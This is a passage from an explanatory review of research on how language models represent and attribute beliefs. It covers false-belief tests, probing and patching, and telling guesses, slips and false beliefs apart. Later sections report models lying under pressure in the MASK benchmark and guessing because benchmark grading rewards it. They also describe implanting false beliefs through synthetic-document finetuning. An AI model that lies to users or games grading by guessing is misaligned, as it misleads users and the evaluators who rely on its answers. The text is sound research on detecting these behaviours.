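| Drop when the belief is false, "Mary believes" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models almost always accepted that a third person, such as Mary, believed something false, but often did not accept that the user did. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that they confirmed 95% of false beliefs stated in the third person and 62.6% of those stated in the first. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs and 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, confirmed over 90% of the true ones and 14.4% of the false ones.

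James Zou, the senior researcher on the study, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells a model that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes is in use. The model explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%". Zou points out that an AI tutor has to recognise what a student is confused about to help them.

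The models also had trouble with the truth principle of epistemic logic, which holds that only true things can be known. Applying it twice shows that if James knows that Mary knows X, then X is true. According to Dolan, some leading models, such as Gemini 2 Flash, handled such sentences well, but even correct answers often came with inconsistent reasoning. The models sometimes relied on the principle and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. When someone claimed to know something false, the models rarely pointed out the contradiction. They tried to check the sentence or just rejected it.

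### Failed attribution or a habit of fact-checking

The difference between "I" and "Mary" is hard to explain if models can't represent a false belief, because the belief is equally false in both cases. A model could also answer both questions correctly by repeating what it has just read, so something must lead it away from that answer when the believer is the user. Training to correct users' errors is the most obvious possible cause.

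In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation in August 2026 on ten *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The newest were four versions of Qwen 3.5, and the others came from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Nguyen and Salim replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "was told" and "seriously doubt". On average, models confirmed "I believe" statements 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap ranged from 50 points for "I vaguely remember" to −14 points for "I seriously doubt".

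The negative gap is good evidence of fact-checking. When a user seriously doubts a claim, a model that checks the claim will tend to answer yes if it is false, because the user is right to doubt it, and no if it is true. A model that merely had trouble with false sentences would not show this reversal.

The 50-point gap is harder to interpret, because "remember" is factive, like "know". Nobody can remember that Napoleon won at Waterloo, so "no" is a defensible answer to "Do I vaguely remember that Napoleon won at Waterloo?", even though the benchmark marks it wrong. The five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims when users said they were 0% to 80% confident, but their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points when users said they were "100% confident". This may be because the models similarly treat complete confidence as a claim to knowledge.

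Nguyen and Salim also looked at the reasoning that models wrote before answering. In about 43% of their sample, the reasoning consisted mainly of checking the claim. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To find out whether the checking caused the errors, they added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows the average accuracy on false claims.

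| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

One instruction not to check the claim removed more than half of the errors for the ordinary belief verbs. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs but confuse this task with judging whether the claim is true.

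One weakness is that the right answer is always yes, as it was always no in the original faux pas questions. An instruction could raise the score just by making a model more agreeable. Even permission to check raised the score, so some of the gain may come from any extra instruction. Nguyen and Salim ruled out a general bias towards yes in a separate experiment on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they reduced the model's internal attention to the claim, it confirmed 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%, while its accuracy in judging the same kind of claim false fell only from 83% to 80%. The method barely helped the other nine models. Questions whose right answer is no, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", would be a better control, and Nguyen and Salim suggest them for future work.

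The wording may mislead models as well. People seldom say they believe something and then ask whether they believe it, so a model could reasonably take the question as a request to check the claim, much as older children may suspect a trick in a true-belief test. Dolan reports that changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan suggests the drop shows superficial pattern matching, but "really" also invites doubt in ordinary conversation.

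A tendency to fact-check explains the evidence better than an inability to attribute false beliefs does. This tendency still matters to users who want a faithful record of what they said. It may also differ in closed commercial models, which Nguyen and Salim did not test.

### Beliefs and other outdated records

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend testing language models as researchers test animals, by ruling out simpler explanations one at a time. They ask for controls beyond Kosinski's, including controls for learned associations.

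An observer could say where Sally thinks the marble is by using only a general ability to notice that a record no longer matches the facts. Psychologists already have a control for this. Someone photographs the marble in the basket, Anne then moves it to the box, and the observer is asked where the marble is in the photograph. The correct answer is again the basket, but this question isn't about anyone's beliefs.

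Sahin and colleagues compared the two kinds of task, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model. They found that internal components sensitive to such mismatches respond in both kinds, and even in tasks that use no natural language. So the model passes false-belief tests partly by using components that are not specific to minds. They leave open whether the model also does something specific to belief.

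A photograph can't stand in for the character in every test in this section. A photograph of the cat in the basket does not change when Mark phones to say that he has moved the cat, and it has no behaviour to predict. For Kosinski's informed John and SimpleToM's questions about behaviour, the model therefore has to work out how new information changes what a character believes and what the character will then do, which takes more than noticing an outdated record.

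## What language models encode about characters' beliefs

When a language model answers that John will look in the basket, it may have kept John's belief separate from the cat's real location, or it may have used a shortcut that gives the same word. Researchers can look inside the model to see whether it stores anything about John separately from the facts, and whether its answer depends on what it stores. As a model reads a story, each of its layers represents each *token*, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers study activations in three main ways:

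- A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, trained to read some property off the activations, such as whether a character believes a statement. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold.
- *Steering* adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model is running, to see whether its answer changes.
- *Activation patching* copies activations from a run on one story into a run on another, to see whether the answer changes as predicted.

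A probe can show only that a model's activations contain information about a character's beliefs. Steering and patching change the activations, so they can show that what was changed affects the model's answer.

### Decoding Noor's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories from BigToM, such as the one about Noor the barista, each followed by a statement. They trained probes on the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. Some probes were trained to predict whether the statement was true, and others whether the story's main character would think it was true.

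| Noor and the swap | Statement: the pitcher contains | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She sees it | almond milk | yes | yes |
| She sees it | oat milk | no | no |
| She misses it | almond milk | yes | no |
| She misses it | oat milk | no | yes |

The best head indicated whether the statement was true with 97.8% accuracy, averaged over 100 splits of the data. For the character's belief, the best head reached only 78.3%, and most heads did no better than guessing (50%). Another kind of probe identified which of the four rows applied with 79.0% accuracy, against 25% for guessing.

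The four-way probe could succeed without any information about what Noor believes. Suppose a head encodes only whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Each row is a different combination of these two facts, so a four-way probe could identify every row from them. A linear probe for Noor's belief could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%, because no weighted sum of the two facts gives the right answer in all four. The ten best heads averaged between 76.5% and 78.3%, slightly but reliably above that limit. The best head was about as accurate when the character missed the change (76.2%) as when the character saw it (80.7%), whereas a probe that got three rows right would be perfect in one case and at chance in the other. A few heads therefore probably hold some information about the content of the belief.

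Zhu and colleagues then steered Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, along the directions the probes had found. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the character's belief.

| Steering direction | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, true belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 95% | 47% | 73% |
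| Random | 33% | 97% | 49% | 72% |
| The character believes the statement | 30% | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| The statement is false | 49% | 84% | 46% | 65% |
| The character believes it and it is false | 66% | 85% | 74% | 63% |

Steering along the direction for the character's belief had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts may have overwhelmed it. The direction that worked best came from the four-way probe, so it may represent little more than the character having missed the change. DeepSeek's results fit this interpretation, because its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, and the share of stories in which it got both right only went from 37% to 38%. Mistral's share rose from 31% to 58%, but a general push away from the facts could also have caused this by offsetting the model's strong bias towards them.

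*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Information about the facts generally appeared in the first layers, and information about the character's belief in the middle ones. Probes were more accurate on larger models and on models with further training to follow instructions. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes were not just fitting noise. They could still have been detecting what the character saw rather than what the character believed, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with both.

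They also found that changes to the prompt that should not matter, such as adding ten random tokens, could make the character's belief harder to decode, while information about the facts was more stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied similar probes to a model that takes video as input and reported that many of the model's attention heads also encoded the main character's belief.

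### How a model retrieves a belief

Probing does not explain how a model gets from a story to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked this out for very simple stories. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, they found these steps:

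1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first.
2. It copies Bob's mark and the bottle's mark to the word "beer", where they sit beside the mark for "first drink". This binds the three together, and the information is there in layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model carries copies of their marks to the last token of the prompt.
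4. Attention heads match these copies with the ones stored at "beer" and bring back the mark for "first drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that mark to find the word "beer" itself and bring it back. This is the *answer lookback*.

In a *lookback*, a model stores information beside a label, then uses a copy of the label to fetch that information later. This suits tasks where the model reads the story before the question.

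The best evidence for these steps comes from a patching experiment with two stories. In one, the right answer was coffee, the second drink. In the other, the characters and containers came in the opposite order and the drinks were new, so the right answer was tea, the first drink. Copying the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56 changed the answer to tea, as expected if the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to *beer*, which was not the right answer in either story. This result was predicted, because at that stage the last token encodes only "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer.

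Prakash and colleagues ran each experiment on 80 story pairs for which the model answered correctly, and found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. However, nothing in these five steps is specific to belief, since the same retrieval would work for the question "What did Bob put in the bottle?"

### When one character watches another

The right answer to "What does Bob believe the *cup* contains?" is "unknown", because Carla filled it and nothing indicates that Bob saw her. Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the answer to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues traced this change to a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*.

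At the sentence about watching, the model creates a label for who can see whom. It keeps one copy of the label there and passes another to the question. Between layers 24 and 31, it matches the two copies and retrieves information about the character being watched, probably Carla's mark. It can then find what Carla put in the cup and give that as Bob's belief.

Patching supports this account. The researchers copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not, to test whether the model would then answer as if he could. Patching only the sentence about watching worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, patching either one alone failed because the two copies of the label no longer matched, but patching both together worked.

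These experiments separate perceptual access from belief content better than the early probes do, because the label for who can see whom and the mark for the drink are in different places and have different functions. But the prompt included instructions that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character had no belief. The experiments therefore show how a model applies a rule about perceptual access, not whether it would apply one without being instructed to. The mechanism may also have limits. With three characters, all three models could answer when nobody could see anyone else, but none could do so consistently when some characters could see others.

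### Belief content without perceptual access

Stating a belief outright separates the two more directly. If a story says "Anna believes the cup is blue", the model doesn't need to know what Anna saw. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares such *asserted* beliefs with *derived* ones, which the model has to work out from what a character saw. In the derived version, two people paint a cup different colours and Carol sees only one of them do it. Steele and colleagues randomised the order of painting so that a model could not pass by repeating the last colour.

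Swapping which painter Carol saw changed the answer in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, while adding a sentence about what someone saw did not change asserted beliefs. Beliefs based on what a character saw and asserted beliefs still depended on overlapping parts of the activations. In models without instruction training, a pattern that controlled answers about one kind of belief also controlled answers about the other, with 74% to 97% of its full effect. Asserted beliefs involve no perceptual access, so the shared part must carry the content of the belief.

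However, this part, which Steele and colleagues call a *value slot*, is not specific to belief. When the story also stated the cup's true colour, a pattern trained to change answers about Anna's belief changed answers about the facts almost as much. A separate *router* at the end of the question selected whether the model answered with the believed colour or the true one. Patching in the belief router from a story about a different object in a different colour made the model answer every time with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other story.

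The same components also seem to serve purposes other than belief. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han report that models use this arrangement of slot and router for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. Similarly, Sahin and colleagues found that a group of attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, responds to both false beliefs and outdated photographs. A later group retrieves the answer.

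Sahin and colleagues then steered the first group on belief stories. A direction taken from photograph stories shifted the answers 111% as much as one taken from belief stories. A direction taken from Python programs, in which a copied list either keeps its old value or changes with the original, shifted them 75% as much. Nobody in the photograph or Python tasks sees or misses anything, so the shared signal can't be perceptual access. It indicates only that a record is out of date, not what the record contains, so it isn't belief content either. Sahin and colleagues suggest that this signal determines whether the model fetches the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches it. Because the model had only two places to choose from, they could not rule out a simpler bias towards the old one.

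### The missing comparison with ignorance

None of these studies compares ignorance with false belief in matched stories. Zhu, Bortoletto and their colleagues compared true with false beliefs, and every BigToM character starts with a definite belief. Sahin and colleagues compared up-to-date with outdated records. Steele and colleagues gave every character a belief about the colour.

Prakash and colleagues' main stories include ignorance but not false belief, because each container is filled once and never changes. To study false belief, they used BigToM. Patching the sentence about whether the character saw the change also switched Llama-3-70B's answers between true and false beliefs in BigToM's stories, with a similar pattern across layers. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The parts of the activations that held the marks differed between the two sets of stories, so a probe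 trained on one set might fail on the other.

A better test would use three versions of one story. Someone fills a bottle with beer and later replaces the beer with tea. Carla sees both events, only the first, or neither. A signal that marks only that Carla missed something would appear in the last two versions. A representation of what she believes should contain beer when she saw only the first event, and no drink when she saw neither. The distinction matters because models can identify what a character perceived and still fail to infer the resulting belief, according to evidence cited in *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to list characters' beliefs explicitly.

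*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) uses patching to study beliefs about other people's beliefs in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. It separates out questions that a model could answer using only the facts or a shorter chain of beliefs, since a correct answer to one of those gives little evidence that the model follows the full chain.

### Decoded but not necessarily used

If a probe can decode a character's belief, the activations contain enough information to work out that belief, but the model may not use that information. Some of the gridworld networks that competed for food held information about what their rival could see but did not act on it, and steering Mistral along the direction for a character's belief did not change its answers.

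A probe can also lead researchers to look in the wrong place. Steele and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. It was always right in layers 1 to 28, perhaps only because it could detect the word "believes" nearby. However, the model separated belief from reality with a router at the end of the question, not with the value slot at the colour words.

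Removing a component is a stronger test of whether the model uses it. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B during an otherwise normal run, accuracy on questions about the character's belief fell from 96% to zero, and the model's answers shifted towards the true colour. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This shows that the model relies on the router for these prompts, though not necessarily for others. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a similar caution that patching shows a causal contribution in a particular set-up, not the whole algorithm.

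Philosophers have proposed further conditions for calling an internal state a belief. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applies four of them to what models themselves hold true: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity across subjects. Similar conditions are useful for beliefs that a model attributes to others. A successful probe shows accuracy on the stories tested, but showing use requires an intervention. Evidence on uniformity is mixed. The best steering direction that Zhu and colleagues found on BigToM raised Mistral's score on false-belief questions in another benchmark, ToMi, from 63.8% to 71.0%. However, Prakash and colleagues found that the same kind of information occupied different parts of the activations in different sets of stories.

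## Telling an AI system's own errors from its ignorance

In the last two sections, the language model was the observer. When the question is what the model itself knows, the model is the agent, and the observer is an evaluator who has the right answers. Engineers call a plausible but false answer a *hallucination*, whatever caused it. It has at least four possible causes:

- The model has no settled view and guesses.
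- It has a settled false belief.
- It slips, although it answers the same question correctly in other circumstances.
- It states something it does not believe, for example because the prompt gives it a reason to lie.

A single wrong answer is consistent with all four cases, so the observer needs to see how the model behaves when something changes. The table shows the behaviour to expect in each case.

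| Cause of the wrong answer | Ask the plain question several times | Penalise errors but not "I don't know" | Keep the prompt but remove any reason to lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess | different answers | abstains | different answers |
| False belief | same wrong answer | same wrong answer | same wrong answer |
| Slip | right answer | abstains, unless it is confident | same wrong answer |
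| Lie | right answer, if it knows it | depends on what it gains by lying | right answer, if it knows it |

### Asking the same question again

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model with a settled belief would have given the same date each time, so these answers look like guesses.

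Comparing answers word for word would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, give the formula as

SE ≈ −(1/C) Σ log p(cᵢ | x)

where x is the prompt, C is the number of groups, and p(cᵢ | x) is the probability that an answer falls in group i. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is 0. If the answers are spread evenly over five meanings, it is log 5, or about 1.6.

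High entropy in a model's answers is good evidence of guessing, provided the question is clear. Low entropy is weaker evidence of belief, because an ignorant model may favour one guess, like the ignorant Sallys who prefer baskets. If a model gives 1 January as the birthday of most people it knows nothing about, its repeated answers about one of them will usually agree even though it has no belief about that person's birthday. An observer could measure this tendency by asking for the birthdays of invented people.

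### Ignorance or a slip

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) used repeated questions to separate wrong answers due to missing knowledge from wrong answers given despite having the knowledge. They tested three small open-weight models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on two large sets of trivia-style questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model saw three worked examples and then answered each question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a model as knowing the answer if all six attempts were right, and as lacking the knowledge if all six were wrong.

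Llama was right all six times on 66% of the TriviaQA questions, wrong all six times on 31%, and had mixed results on only 3%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 31%, 64% and 5%.

Simhi and colleagues then used a different prompt to repeat the questions whose answers each model knew. The table shows how often the models now got them wrong.

| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
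| Tells the model to be truthful and accurate | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| Asks for help in the voice of some character | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| Describes Bob, a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Begins with three questions answered wrongly | 11–18% | 16–24% |

For example, Llama normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The prompt about Bob might lead a model to play a weak student, and errors made in that role would not be slips. But the instruction to be truthful doesn't call for such a role, and it produced almost as many errors.

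Slips were also easier to fix. Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9–51% of slips, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 1–3% of wrong answers to questions the model had never got right. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues instead steered the model by adding the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of slips and 5–7% of the other errors. Since it corrected some of the other errors too, six wrong answers do not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

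However, this method does not separate ignorance from false belief. It groups a model that answers "Sydney" six times when asked for Australia's capital with one that names six different wrong cities. The "error" in the title of the 2024 paper is a slip by a model that knows the answer. To find settled false beliefs, an observer would also have to check whether the six wrong answers agree.

### Confident slips

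Many methods for catching hallucinations assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on slips, using three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the slips still counted as certain. *HACK* reports a similar range, 9–43%, for more natural prompts.

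Some slips would cross any confidence threshold by chance, but confident slips recur on the same questions across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they are at least partly systematic. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two prompts' sets of slips as the number of questions in both divided by the number in either. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by token probability, the overlap was 26–41% for confident slips and 5–14% for random sets of slips of the same size.

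On a single prompt, a confident slip looks the same as a false belief because the model repeats the same wrong answer without hedging. An observer can tell them apart only by changing the prompt. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low also miss these cases, but probes trained on the model's activations caught more of them. The models in these studies date from 2024 and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the rates may differ in current systems.

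### Stated confidence and calibration

An observer can also ask the model how confident it is in each answer. These reports are useful only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 90% confidence in each of 200 answers, about 180 should be right. If only 120 are, it is overconfident.

Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, so it can't show which wrong answers the model believed. A model that gets 60% of all questions right and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help separate knowledge from guesses. The observer also needs to check that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

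Simhi and colleagues cite evidence that models' own reports of certainty are often unreliable. Token probabilities can be misleading too, especially after training to follow instructions. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of slips had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) proposes grading whether a response suits what the model could have known, so that a confident error counts differently from a hedged one. Some of its questions ask for a value that is missing from a supplied document. These work like the ignorance controls in experiments with children and apes, because the observer knows in advance that the model can't have the answer. Any specific value the model gives is therefore a fabrication.

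### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that we should expect some errors from a model that has only learned to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This explains why models are ignorant of some facts, but not why they still guess after further training meant to make them reliable.

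The explanation that Kalai and colleagues give for the guessing is that the usual tests reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model whose probability of being right is p can then expect

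p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering and 0 from abstaining. The first is larger exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Model A abstains on those 40 questions. Model B guesses, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
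| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. Ordinary grading ranks B above A, although the two know the same things and B makes 30 false statements, so a developer who picks the model with the best score will pick B.

The argument shows that ordinary grading favours guessing, but it doesn't test whether models would guess less if the grading changed. Other causes may also contribute. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), for instance, looks inside the network for the reason models answer instead of abstaining.

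An observer can also use stated penalties to measure a model's confidence. If the model answers a question at t = 0.5 but abstains at t = 0.9, its credence is probably between the two. Changing the price of Sally's look narrowed down her credence in the same way. Both methods assume that the agent's choices respond to the stakes. A model trained to guess may answer at every threshold, which would reveal little about its credence.

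### Belief under pressure

A model may also know the right answer and state something else on purpose. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement one does not believe in order to get someone else to believe it. Its three-step test compares what a model states under pressure with what it answers when it has no reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

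1. The model receives a hand-written prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. A second language model works out which position each response takes, and a program compares them.

If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show a lack of knowledge, the model counts as having "no belief", and its statement under pressure can't be a lie. A model that sincerely repeats a false belief counts as inaccurate but honest.

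Ren and colleagues evaluated 30 models and list figures for ten of them. Those ten lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

Some of these lies could be slips, since harmless changes to a prompt also produced wrong answers in the models Simhi and colleagues tested. But those slips were much rarer than the lies here. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. An equally elaborate prompt that gives the model no reason to lie would be a more direct control.

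The method also assumes that the neutral answer is the model's belief. A model that had a reason to hide what it knows in both conversations would give the same false answer each time and appear honest but mistaken. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one kind of MASK prompt that gives the model the facts privately while encouraging it to give the user a false account. This avoids the problem because the observer knows what information the model has without asking it.

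### Implanting a false belief

In most of these methods, the observer has no independent way to check what the model believes. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the belief themselves, as Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did in *Believe It or Not* using *synthetic document finetuning*. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which some false claim is true, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write 40,000 textbook passages, news articles and other documents set in that world, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

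A model that has only learned to repeat the claim might still not believe it, so Slocum and colleagues tested three things.

- *Generality*: does the model use the claim when nobody mentions it? For the cake example, it had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness*: does the belief survive a challenge? The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
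- *Internal representation*: do the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements?

They compared this training with two simpler methods, using 24 false claims that ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. One method edited the part of the network associated with the fact, and the edited models mostly failed to apply the claim elsewhere. The other method used a persuasive prompt. Prompted models applied the claim widely but often gave it up when challenged, so they had probably been going along with the prompt. The trained models applied the claim and defended it, except for the most absurd claims. More reasoning before answering made little difference. However, the model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so neither "believes it" nor "does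 not believe it" describes this model well.

Ordinary truth probes, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they did the same for prompted models, whose apparent beliefs collapsed under challenge, so passing an ordinary probe is weak evidence of belief. A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted claims, and searched for any single direction in the model's activations that separated false statements from true ones across subjects. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even detection does not prove disbelief, because the probe seemed to respond partly to how ordinary a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal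 text does.

Researchers can use models like these to check the other methods on a known case. A model with a successfully implanted belief should repeat the same wrong answer, keep it when it loses points for errors, and give it whether or not it has a reason to lie. A method that classifies such a model as ignorant or dishonest is wrong.

Training a new model for each claim takes a lot of compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any fact inside a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When challenged,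 the model gave up the facts more often than models trained on a single claim did.

Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the rate again. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training makes the measure harder to trust, because a model can learn to stop citing the prompt without coming to believe what is in it. So they also used a measure they had not trained against: how strongly the model's activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" as it answered. The original model showed a clear signal of this kind for false facts in the tag, but the trained models did not.

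### Whether these systems have beliefs

Some researchers deny that language models have any beliefs to measure. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and tracking the truth turned out to help. A model trained to predict text might likewise come to track truth because that improves its predictions. This reply shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs. It also doesn't address other doubts, such as whether a model's words refer to anything in the world.

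Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that an observer can identify a model's beliefs from behaviour alone. People reveal their credences through bets, but it is unclear whether a model cares about winning a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal representation of truth that meets four conditions, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
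- *Coherence*: it gives matching results for sentences that mean the same thing, and opposite results for a sentence and its negation.
- *Uniformity*: it works the same way across subjects, so an observer can read beliefs on new topics.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

No single condition is enough. One early probe for truth was over 80% accurate on common facts, but fell to 40–60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is too easy to satisfy, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true". The direction that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. To test for use, a researcher can push the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards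 falsity and see whether the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues instead define belief by what an agent would do, without requiring any particular internal representation. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition: an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.

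In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is, and either defends or retreats. A second agent, the target, sees only this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller's best strategy is to defend whether it is strong or weak, and the target's is to attack only if the signaller retreats. When the signaller is weak, it defends and the target holds back, as the target would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. If the target had observed that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. By the definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

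But the target is only 90% sure. With the same pay-offs, it would also hold back if it were 51% sure, and under the definition it would still count as having a false belief, though "no settled view" would describe it better. An observer using the definition therefore can't tell a false belief from a guess without also varying the stakes.

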